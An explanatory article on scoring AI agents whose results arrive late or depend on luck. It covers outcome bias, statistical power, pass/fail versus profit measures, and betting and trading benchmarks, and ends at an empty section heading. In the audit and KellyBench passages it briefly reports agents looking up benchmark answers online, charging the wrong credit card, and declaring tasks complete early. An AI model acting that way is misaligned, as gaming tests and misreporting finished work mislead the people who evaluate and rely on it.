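# Evaluating AI agents whose actions have delayed or noisy outcomes

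## Why delayed and noisy outcomes make agents hard to score

AI agents that trade, bet, forecast, set prices or run a business are hard to score because their results arrive late, depend partly on luck, or both. Profit depends on both how well the agent chose and what happened afterwards, and by the time the results come in, a different version of the agent may be running.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through tasks with several steps and uncertain results, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. Developers usually start from a language model and add tools such as a memory, a computer interface and a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added layer "scaffolding".

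Software tasks are relatively easy to score. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a reported problem from a public code repository and then runs the project's tests. The agent passes only if its change fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of an attempt as the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. This definition works for flight booking because the reservation has either been made or not by the time the attempt ends.

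If an agent gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, the forecast can't be scored until the vote, and even then one election can't show whether 70% was right. A trade has a new price every day, but the price moves for reasons unrelated to the agent's reasoning. Pricing decisions are probably the hardest of the three to score, since customers who dislike a price rise may leave months later, and nobody observes what they would have done at the old price. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) builds these difficulties into a simulated software company, which the agent runs for 500 simulated days. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, mistakes surface later as lost customers and a damaged reputation, and customer tastes, the economy and competitors keep changing. Each model had three runs, and even the strongest did not make a profit consistently across them.

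### Decisions and their results

People readily judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate each decision, and the thinking behind it, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died, although the physician knew the same facts and took the same risk in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

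Only twenty students took part, and each saw both versions of every case, so many of them remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the heart case with 692 people and showed each of them only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a wider gap than the students showed. The 44 participants who said that the outcome should not count also showed a gap, with average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Psychologists call this outcome bias. An engineer who can see the profit column while reviewing a trading agent's log is in much the same position as these participants.

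Outcomes are still evidence. Baron and Hershey told their students everything the physician knew, so the outcome gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. An evaluator who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably infer something from a bad result. The results of a series of similar decisions also provide information about the odds. Both points apply to AI agents, because the evaluator rarely has a full account of what the agent could have known, and an agent may make the same kind of decision thousands of times. But it is a mistake to treat one result, or a short run of results, as conclusive.

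For any single action, the relation is simple:

*outcome = expected value of the action + luck*

The outcome is what finally happened. The expected value is the average result if the same action were repeated many times, given what could be known when the agent took it. From here on, "decision quality" means this expected value. Luck is the outcome minus the expected value. It averages zero by definition, because the expected value already includes every foreseeable influence on the result.

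### An agent that buys contracts

For example, an agent might trade contracts on a prediction market, where each contract pays $1 if a particular future event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The agent pays $0.50 each for contracts that are worth $0.52 on average, because 52 in every 100 pay out in the long run. It buys ten a day, on ten unrelated events, and each contract settles after 90 days. There are no fees.

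Suppose a good agent buys contracts for $0.50 each, with an expected profit of $0.02 per contract, a 4% return. Each contract ends in a profit or loss of $0.50, so no single result reveals the expected profit. A win combines $0.02 from the agent's decision with $0.48 of good luck, and a loss combines the same $0.02 gain with $0.52 of bad luck.

The expected profit on 100 contracts is $2. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from their average, is about $0.50 for one contract. If the contracts are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of their number, so for 100 contracts it is about $0.50 × √100, or $5. The agent could make $7 on one batch of 100 and lose $3 on the next, and neither result would be unusual. It loses money on 31% of batches and breaks even on another 7%.

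An agent with no skill, which pays $0.50 for contracts worth $0.50, makes a profit in 46% of its batches, compared with 62% for the good agent. A manager who kept only the agents that made money would dismiss the good agent more than a third of the time and keep the unskilled one almost half the time.

### Bias, variance and power

A score is biased when its average over many repetitions differs from the quantity the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the market charged a fee of one cent per contract and the agent's ledger left it out. The agent would look one cent per contract better than it is, and collecting more data wouldn't correct the error.

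Stock-trading agents face a larger version of the same problem. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six language models as traders of 56 large US stocks. Holding all 56 in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. The 56 stocks did better because Wang's list consists of companies that are still large today. Anyone who picked stocks at random from that list and stayed invested would, on average, have appeared skilled.

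Graders can also introduce bias. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) models each score as a function of true performance, plus the grader's bias, plus random error. With only one grader, an evaluator cannot separate performance from bias.

Variance is the spread of a score around its own average (the standard deviation is its square root), and more data does reduce it. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of an average and equals the standard deviation of one case divided by the square root of the number of cases. For the contract agent's average profit over 100 contracts, the standard error is $0.50 / 10, or five cents. That is more than twice the agent's two-cent edge, so profit is still nearly useless as a measure of this agent after 100 contracts, even though it is unbiased.

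In Wang's study, the returns of two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average when only the random seed (a number that sets arbitrary details of the test) changed. The average returns of the best and worst models in the 2026 period were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model would depend a good deal on the seed.

How much data is enough? Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Its counterpart is the significance level, the probability that the test reports a difference where there is none. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, and to reach both, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to set the threshold, and another 0.84 to clear it four times in five. For the contract agent the number of cases is

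*(2.8 × $0.50 / $0.02)² = 70² = 4,900 contracts*

The number of contracts needed grows with the inverse square of the edge, so an edge half as large needs four times as many. With only 100 contracts, the same test would detect a difference from zero about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected for an agent with no edge at all.

Published estimates of how many runs or agents an evaluation needs differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the size of the effect relative to the noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that detecting a 2% improvement in the share of tasks an agent solves at the first attempt takes nine runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95% power. An evaluator can start all of those runs on the same morning. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes 17 agents per group. The study's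 groups had between 6 and 16, so a finding of "no difference" could easily hide a real gap of that size. The contract agent's edge is much smaller, at one twenty-fifth of a standard deviation.

Forecasting agents are often among the harder agents to score. In simulations for *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents' predictions, 50 rounds were more than enough to distinguish an agent from random guessing. But detecting the small simulated edges over the market's own forecast would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions, so the evaluation would have to run for years.

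These calculations assume that the cases are independent, and in markets they often aren't. If the contract agent's ten daily purchases all depended on one event, the 100 contracts would act like ten large bets, and the standard deviation of the total would be about $16 instead of $5. Repeated backtests have a similar weakness. The repeated runs in the study of obfuscated financial data all used the same market history, so they measured how much the agents' results varied on that history but didn't test whether the results would hold on another.

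### What delay adds

By the end of day 100, the contract agent has bought 1,000 contracts, but only the 100 from its first ten days have settled. After that, ten more settle each day, all bought 90 days earlier. The agent buys its 4,900th contract on day 490, and that contract settles on day 580, so a test with the usual statistical power takes about 19 months.

Over 19 months, the developer may replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions. Other traders may also notice the cheap contracts and bid the price up to $0.52, which ends the agent's advantage even though the agent hasn't changed. If either happened on day 11, the first 100 results, complete on day 100, would describe an agent or a market that no longer exists. Waiting for more outcomes reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it also makes the older outcomes less likely to describe the agent in use, and no choice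 of waiting time avoids this tradeoff.

Outside markets, too, operators have less data on the measures closest to what they care about. Ren and Ahn studied a business-analysis agent whose logs for one period held more than 22,000 steps but only 8,537 turns of conversation, 4,393 sessions and 1,136 users. Operators can see a failed step immediately, but they must wait longer to learn whether a satisfied user comes back. After a successful session, the median gap before a return was 18 hours.

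In a business, costs usually arrive before revenue, so an early score can reward doing very little. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models think up businesses and compete for profit with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all 15 businesses had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. A competing business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Its spending might have paid off by Christmas, but 77 hours was too short to tell.

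A longer evaluation window helps only if the agent lasts through it. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of online retail, and in two of the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent went bankrupt as early as day 17, before any revenue had settled.

### The order of work

An evaluator first has to choose what to measure. A success rate (the share of attempts that meet a pass/fail criterion), a realised return (what the agent actually gained or lost, luck included) and an average of decision quality can each rank the same agents differently. Scoring decision quality also requires a reference value, an independent estimate of what each contract was worth when the agent bought it. The $0.52 figure is stipulated here, but in practice the evaluator isn't given one. Because outcomes are delayed, the evaluator must next decide how to treat the 900 open contracts. After scoring the agent, the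 evaluator has to keep monitoring both the agent and the market for changes. Finally, the evaluator has to test the assumptions, because small errors matter a great deal. A reference value of $0.50 instead of $0.52 would be off by less than 4% but would erase the agent's entire edge.

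## Deciding when a success rate is enough

Most benchmarks for AI agents report a success rate. This works well when all successes are about equally valuable, all failures are about equally bad, and someone can check the result soon after the agent finishes. A trading agent's main decisions rarely meet these conditions, although some of its routine work does.

### Building and scoring a pass/fail benchmark

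The designer of a pass/fail benchmark writes a set of tasks, each with a starting situation and a criterion for success. The agent attempts each task, and a grader, usually a short program, records 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The success rate is the average of these scores. Anthropic advises designers to choose tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to write a sample solution for each to prove it can be solved.

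A different set of tasks would have given a slightly different rate. To measure this uncertainty, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible tasks. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent tasks, the standard error is

*√(p × (1 − p) / n)*

If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, the binomial standard error of its success rate is 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 70%.

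A comparison of two agents is less certain still, because both rates contain error and the two variances add up. Suppose one agent's true rate is 60% and the other's is 50%. To detect the difference with 80% power at a 5% two-sided significance level, the evaluator needs

*2.8² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385 independent tasks per agent*

With 100 tasks per agent, the same test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Anthropic suggests that developers start with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Even with 50 tasks per agent, the test can reliably detect only effects of about 28 points or more.

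Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both agents, so some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of tasks falls from 385 to about 193 under Miller's formula for paired comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a power calculation that accounts for this shared difficulty.

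These calculations also assume that cases are independent. DROP, a reading test for language models, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large as the one from the simple formula.

### Repeating the same task

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. An agent that passes a task 75% of the time has a 98% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of passing all three.

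Evaluators usually run each task more than *k* times and count the possible selections of *k* runs. Suppose an agent passes a task in six of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and six of these selections contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 for this task is 6/252, or 2.4%. Only four runs failed, so every selection of five contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. The evaluator then averages each measure over all tasks.

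*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* applied this method to ten runs of 500 software tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, these figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, which the average does not show.

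The choice between the two measures depends on what happens to the failed attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the tests, keep the version that works and delete the rest. It makes little sense for a trading agent, because money lost on bad purchases can't be recovered, and nobody knows which purchases were good until the contracts settle. Pass^k is better for an agent that handles money or serves customers. Even then, equal gains in success rate may differ greatly in value. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, pointed out in a 2026 review of capability measures that an improvement from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%.

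Adding tasks reduces the error from both the agent's inconsistency and the choice of tasks, while repeating tasks reduces only the first. In an example from Miller, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, and repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points after one attempt at each and 3.2 points after ten, and it approaches 2.9 points as the number of attempts grows. An evaluator who treated ten attempts at 100 tasks as 1,000 independent tasks would report a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct figure.

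Repeated runs are even less informative for the contract agent. If it buys the same contract in ten runs, those runs show how consistently it decides to buy, but they provide only one outcome.

### What a cut-off discards

Many pass/fail results are converted from numbers. For example, an evaluator might measure an agent's return for the month and then record only whether it exceeded a target. This makes the result easier to report, but a return just above the target counts the same as one far above it.

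The loss is easiest to calculate for a score with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose an improvement to the agent moves the whole curve up slightly. The pass rate rises because some cases cross the cut-off, and the number that cross depends on the height of the curve at that point. For a small change, the share of the information that survives is

*(height of the curve at the cut-off)² / (p × (1 − p))*

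where *p* is the pass rate and the score is in standard deviations. A cut-off at the mean has a height of 0.399 and a pass rate of 50%, so it keeps 0.159 / 0.25, or 64%, of the information. If only 5% of cases pass, the height is 0.103 and the cut-off keeps just 22%. To detect the same small improvement, the evaluator would need about 1.6 times as many cases with the cut-off at the mean, and 4.5 times as many with the stricter one.

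Medical researchers often lose information by using pass/fail outcomes. Erik van Zwet's *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials, two-thirds of which had a pass/fail outcome. The pass/fail trials enrolled more patients on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because some outcomes, such as death, have only two values.

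A cut-off can also reward risk. As van Zwet acknowledges, a change in the spread of results can alter the pass rate while the average stays the same. For example, a trading agent might pass if it earns at least 10% in a month. If its monthly return averages zero with a standard deviation of 5%, it would pass in about 2% of months. Doubling every bet would double the standard deviation and raise the pass rate to 16%, but the average return would still be zero.

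METR compared pass/fail and continuous scoring for measuring agents against human performance, and described continuous scoring as "much more statistically efficient". It also gave reasons to keep pass/fail scoring. Researchers may find it much easier to establish what people achieve in eight hours than to measure human performance at every length of time, and some tasks have no intermediate results to measure.

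### Partial credit

When a task has several steps, an evaluator can give credit for each one to recover some of the information that a pass/fail score loses. Anthropic gives the example of a customer support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. That agent has done better than one that fails immediately, though both would score zero on a pass/fail test.

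Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) propose a Graceful Degradation Score in *Beyond pass@1*. They divide each task into three to six subtasks and assign the subtasks weights that add up to 1. The score is the total weight of the subtasks the agent completes correctly. In one task, the agent must repair a program that sends far too many queries to a database. The agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the supplied tests.

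The weights are a judgement, and they can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent finds the cause and reduces the queries but damages the data, while another finds the cause and keeps the data intact but does not reduce the queries. Under the weights above, the first agent scores 0.60 and the second 0.45. An evaluator who cared more about the data might reasonably assign 0.15, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.20 instead, which would give the first agent 0.30 and the second 0.65.

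Partial credit may change the ranking of models less than one would expect. Khanal and colleagues tested ten models on 396 tasks. On the longest tasks, those that would take a person at least two hours, the models ranked in almost the same order by pass rate and by partial score. Only Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B changed places, and they were about two points apart on both measures. The partial scores were still useful for describing failures. On tasks that take people between 30 minutes and two hours, Llama 3.3 70B passed 39% of the time but had an average partial score of 0.55.

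Tasks graded with partial credit also need repeated runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on workplace software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

### When a higher rate means a worse agent

If every contract costs $0.50, a success rate works well for the contract agent. Wins and losses are the same size, so the average profit per contract is the win rate minus 50%. Evaluating the agent by win rate takes the same 4,900 contracts as evaluating it by profit, because the two scores contain the same information.

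This equivalence no longer holds when prices vary. Suppose one agent buys contracts at $0.90 and wins 88% of the time, while another buys at $0.10 and wins 12% of the time.

| | Price | Win rate | Gain from a win | Loss from a loss | Average profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First agent | $0.90 | 88% | $0.10 | $0.90 | −$0.02 |
| Second agent | $0.10 | 12% | $0.90 | $0.10 | +$0.02 |

Over 1,000 contracts, the first agent would lose $20 on average and the second would make $20. A developer who selected agents by win rate would choose the one that loses money, and more data would make the developer more confident in that choice. Worse, any agent could raise its win rate by buying more expensive contracts.

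An agent breaks even when its win rate equals the loss from a failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a success. This rate is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10), or 90%, for the first agent and 10% for the second. An evaluator could compare each agent's win rate with its break-even rate, but calculating the break-even rate requires the prices, and once those are known it is simpler to add up the profits.

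### FinalityBench

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) found a similar reversal in a simulation of delayed payments. A customer has ordered goods, and the merchant has asked a payment processor to collect the money. The payment will eventually settle or fail. Until then, the merchant has records of the order in four places: the processor's system, the accounting ledger, the order management software and the bank feed. Messages to these systems can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all, so the records often disagree.

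The agent has eight simulated minutes to ship the goods before the customer cancels. It can read the four records, wait, retry the payment, issue a refund, write off the order or pass the case to a person. It can also query the payment's true history, but the query returns "unknown" until the payment has settled or failed. The merchant loses the cost of the goods if the agent ships and the payment fails, and loses the sale if the agent waits too long.

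The benchmark has 321 tasks, including 45 pairs. Within each pair, all four records are identical when the agent receives the case, and the query returns "unknown" for both tasks. One payment later settles and the other fails, so the correct final actions differ. An agent that commits immediately can't tell the two tasks apart.

Sharma tested nine hand-written policies on every task with five random seeds, for a total of 14,445 attempts. One of them, the informed policy, is given in advance the time and manner in which the payment will resolve. A policy's loss is the merchant's final financial position under the informed policy minus its position under the policy being tested. The paired loss averages this loss over the two halves of each pair.

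| Policy | Exactly correct | Average loss, all tasks | Average paired loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knows the resolution in advance | 100.0% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Waits for confirmation before any irreversible action | 85.4% | $31.37 | $103.91 |
| Ships at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | $163.61 | $253.53 |
| Alternates between reading and acting | 54.0% | $128.19 | $116.97 |
| Looks again before irreversible actions | 53.5% | $129.61 | $116.97 |
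| Follows fixed rules for checking again | 34.0% | $204.54 | $146.69 |
| Follows the majority of the four records | 33.5% | $229.06 | $171.02 |
| Acts at random | 21.5% | $258.78 | $252.59 |
| Reads the processor once and commits | 14.0% | $298.84 | $226.73 |

Excluding the informed policy, the policy that ships at the first sign of payment ranks second by accuracy but last by paired loss. It loses an average of $113.07 when the payment settles and $393.99 when it fails. Most payments in the benchmark settle, so the policy is often right, but its mistakes are expensive. The policy that waits for confirmation has the lowest paired loss, at $103.91.

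The early shipper has the worst paired loss, but acting at random is less than a dollar better, and over all 321 tasks the early shipper has the fourth-lowest loss of the eight uninformed policies. The paired measure gives settled and failed payments equal weight, which makes it a good test of whether a policy can handle both, but a merchant's losses depend on how often payments fail. On Sharma's figures for the pairs, shipping early would be cheaper than waiting for confirmation if more than about 82% of payments settled. A merchant would need to know its own settlement rate to choose between the two.

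The gap between the policies widened when success required a correct result in all five runs of a task. The policy that alternates between reading and acting was correct on 54.0% of tasks in a single run but on only 17.4% in all five, because its success depended on which messages happened to arrive. The policy that waits for confirmation stayed at 85.4%, because it relies on the payment's true history.

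Sharma also ran three Gemini models on 86 attempts each. Gemini 3.6 Flash and the confirmation policy were both exactly correct in 93.0% of those attempts, but Flash lost an average of $13.99 and the policy lost $6.30. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was correct less often, at 87.2%, but its average loss was about the same as Flash's, at $13.82. These samples are small, and the models took an irreversible action too early, the mistake the pairs were designed to expose, in only 0.4% of attempts. They lost money mostly through caution.

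The dollar figures depend on costs that Sharma chose, such as $25 for a dispute and 60% of the order value for the goods. The confirmation policy beat every other uninformed policy under all 45 alternative sets of costs, but the full ranking stayed the same under only 20. The confirmation policy's lead is therefore more reliable than the order of the policies in the middle.

### The case for success rates

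A success rate is often the right place to start. When a program can check the result immediately, an evaluator can collect hundreds of outcomes in the time one 90-day contract takes to settle. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Running them in parallel cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

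A success rate also avoids the errors that can come from estimating what an action was worth. Checking that a flight reservation exists, for example, doesn't require comparing the agent's actions with those of an informed policy, which may contain mistakes. When Sharma searched for plans that could beat the informed policy in *FinalityBench*, the first search found them on eight of 40 sampled tasks, and six of those cases revealed mistakes in the policy.

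Pass/fail results are also relatively easy to audit, because anyone can check the record of an attempt against the criterion and see whether the verdict was fair. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were unclear, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After corrections and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

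Audits can also uncover undeserved passes. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks and found agents that had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Some agents booking flights had charged the wrong credit card. An evaluator who finds such behaviour can revise the criterion so that the next version of the test fails any agent that does it.

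The same approach works for parts of the contract agent's job. A program can check within seconds whether the agent bought the intended contract, stayed within its spending limit and avoided placing the same order twice. These errors cost money whatever the contract later pays, and a few hundred varied test orders would give a useful estimate of how often they occur. No pass/fail check can show on the day of the purchase whether $0.50 was a good price.

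## Scoring an agent by what it earned

The direct way to score an agent is to wait until its contracts settle and count the money. Realised return requires no estimate of what a contract was worth, and it reflects everything that costs the agent money, from exchange fees to a mistyped order. But it also includes all of the luck, which an evaluator has to average out or, in some settings, can subtract.

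### Profit, return and growth

Profit is final wealth minus starting wealth. Return is profit as a share of starting wealth or, for a single bet, of the stake. Log growth is

*ln(final wealth / starting wealth)*

Scoring by profit favours agents with more money to invest. Percentage return makes a $1,000 account comparable with a $1 million account, but averaging returns over time can mislead. An agent that loses 50% one month and gains 50% the next has an average monthly return of zero but has lost a quarter of its money. Its log growth is −0.69 in the first month and 0.41 in the second, and the total of about −0.29 is the natural logarithm of 0.75, the fraction of its money that remains.

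The choice of measure matters most when agents decide how much to bet. Suppose the contract agent starts with $1,000, bets a fixed share of its wealth on each $0.50 contract, and waits for each one to settle before buying the next.

| Share staked each time | Average wealth after 100 bets | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | $1,173 | $1,083 |
| 8% | $1,376 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $2,218 | $292 |

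An evaluator who ranked these strategies by average profit would choose the 20% stake, which leaves the typical owner with less than a third of the original money. A few very lucky runs produce the high average. Log growth favours the 4% stake, which is the one that the Kelly criterion recommends:

*share of wealth to stake = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r*

Here *p* is the probability of winning and *r* is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins. The contract agent has *p* = 0.52 and *r* = 1, so the formula gives 0.04. The formula assumes the bettor knows *p*. Overestimating *p* makes the stakes too large, so cautious bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

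The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single run that loses everything makes an agent's average log growth minus infinity, however well its other runs went.

For the contract agent, with a constant stake of one contract, the main difficulty is the wait. The earlier figure of 4,900 contracts came from a two-sided test, which looks for either a profit or a loss. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent makes money can use a one-sided test. At the same 5% significance level and 80% power, this lowers the required difference from 2.8 standard errors to about 2.48:

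*(2.48 × $0.50 / $0.02)² = 62² ≈ 3,850 contracts*

Buying them takes 385 days, and the last one settles on day 475. The evaluator also has to choose the one-sided test before seeing the results, because choosing its direction afterward doubles the rate of false alarms.

### KellyBench: one football season, 25 runs

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) has language models bet on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agent sees each matchday's fixtures and bookmakers' odds, builds a predictive model in a sandbox without internet access, and places its bets. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The simulation then settles the bets and releases the new match statistics. The agent must place at least one bet on each of the 120 matchdays, but the bet can be as small as a penny. Its reward is the change in the logarithm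 of its wealth.

The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no skill loses roughly five pence of every pound staked. Five models, all current in early 2026, each played the season five times, with starting wealth scaled to £100,000.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
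| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100.0% |

Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs ended in profit, and six lost everything.

A developer who ran GPT-5.4 only once could have seen a gain or a loss of a third. If the five results came from a normal distribution, their range of 67 points suggests a standard deviation of about 29 points and a standard error of about 13 points for the average. The average loss of 7.9% is therefore less than one standard error from zero. The model's predictions are better evidence that it had no edge. On the bets they placed, all five models' probabilities were less accurate on average than those implied by the odds.

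Grady and colleagues pooled each model's daily log returns and compared the models in pairs with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks two models' returns together and checks whether one model's returns tend to rank higher. Five of the ten pairs differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, and Opus also beat GLM-5. The top two models did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.209), nor did any two of the bottom three. Because the test uses ranks, the size of a return has little effect on the result, and a day that wipes out the account counts only as the lowest rank.

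Pooling also treats the five runs as independent, which they aren't. When an outsider wins, every run that backed the favourite loses on the same afternoon. If the returns of any two runs on the same day have a correlation of ρ, then *m* runs of *T* days are worth about

*m × T / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

independent days. Five runs of 120 days contain 600 returns, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth only 200. A standard error that ignored the correlation would be too small by a factor of 1.7. More runs would help very little, because even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 240 days. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that their pooling may overstate significance.

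Every run also used the same unusual season. Matches averaged 3.28 goals, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and 82 ended in draws instead of the usual 97. A strategy that happened to favour high-scoring matches would have looked good in all five runs. Testing whether it was any good would require runs on other seasons, and a single run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

### Checking the process as well as the money

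Grady and colleagues therefore also scored how the agents worked. They consulted experts from quantitative betting funds and wrote a rubric with 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. An agent earns two points for staking a fraction of the Kelly amount and one for staking the full amount. It earns a point for handling newly promoted teams separately, which matters because Luton Town had no Premier League matches in the historical data. It earns another for correcting for false positives after testing many strategies.

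Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models, with 26.5% of the available rubric points, followed by GPT-5.4 with 22.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 8.8%. A person with two years' experience of football modelling scored 73.1% and made a 5.1% profit. The profit alone would be weak evidence of skill, because the bettor's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over the season's 39 bets. The rubric score makes skill a more plausible explanation.

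About 55% of the runs that scored five points or fewer went bankrupt, compared with about 8% of those that scored between 11 and 18. Part of this relationship is built in, because the rubric gives points for careful staking. When Grady and colleagues gave the rubric to Opus in three further runs, its score rose to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7%. This is encouraging, but the improvement may be due to chance, since runs of the same model had already differed by more than 60 points. A rubric also measures how closely an agent follows what experts already do, so an agent with a profitable new method could score badly.

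The *KellyBench* logs show that the agent failed to use the betting tools correctly in 13 of the 25 runs, and that in eight it declared the task complete before the season ended. Some of the money that models lost therefore had little to do with poor forecasting, but the returns alone could not separate the two causes.

### Prediction Arena: real money

A model tested on a past season may remember the results, and testing on live markets avoids this risk. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The agents could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. They could put at most 15% of their account into any one market.

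| Model | Return after 34 days | Return after 57 days | Winning share of settled positions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | −4.4% | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 15.4% |

All six models lost money. The one that lost the least won fewer than a third of its settled positions, while the one with the highest win rate lost a fifth of its account.

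The design used by Zhang and colleagues can't support their firm conclusion that differences in skill, not market luck, explain the spread in returns. Each model had only one account, so the experiment couldn't measure how much returns would differ between two accounts run by the same model. In Wang's stock-trading experiments, runs of the same model differed by 5.2 points on average, more than the gap between GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2 in Zhang and colleagues' results.

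The number of trades also overstates the evidence. The six agents made 2,916 trades, but weather bets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. On 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions, the Grok 4.20 account was up 15.5% from its starting value. Five days later, it fell 9% in just over five hours when several related positions lost together.

Some positions were still open, so the results depend on how the researchers valued them. They used the bid price, at which the agent could sell immediately. This is cautious and records a loss as soon as the agent buys. If the bid price of the contract agent's 900 open contracts were $0.49, its account would show a $9 loss on them, although their expected profit is $18.

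For the last four weeks, the same six models could also trade real money on Polymarket, another prediction market. They lost 1.1% on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the best return, 0.00%, because it made no trades. When most agents lose money, scoring agents by realised return favours one that doesn't trade.

Newer models had only a three-day trial with simulated money. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket in that time, though the same model lost two-thirds of its money on average in *KellyBench*. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that market movements alone could explain a 5% difference over three days.

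### CEO Arena: eight companies in one market

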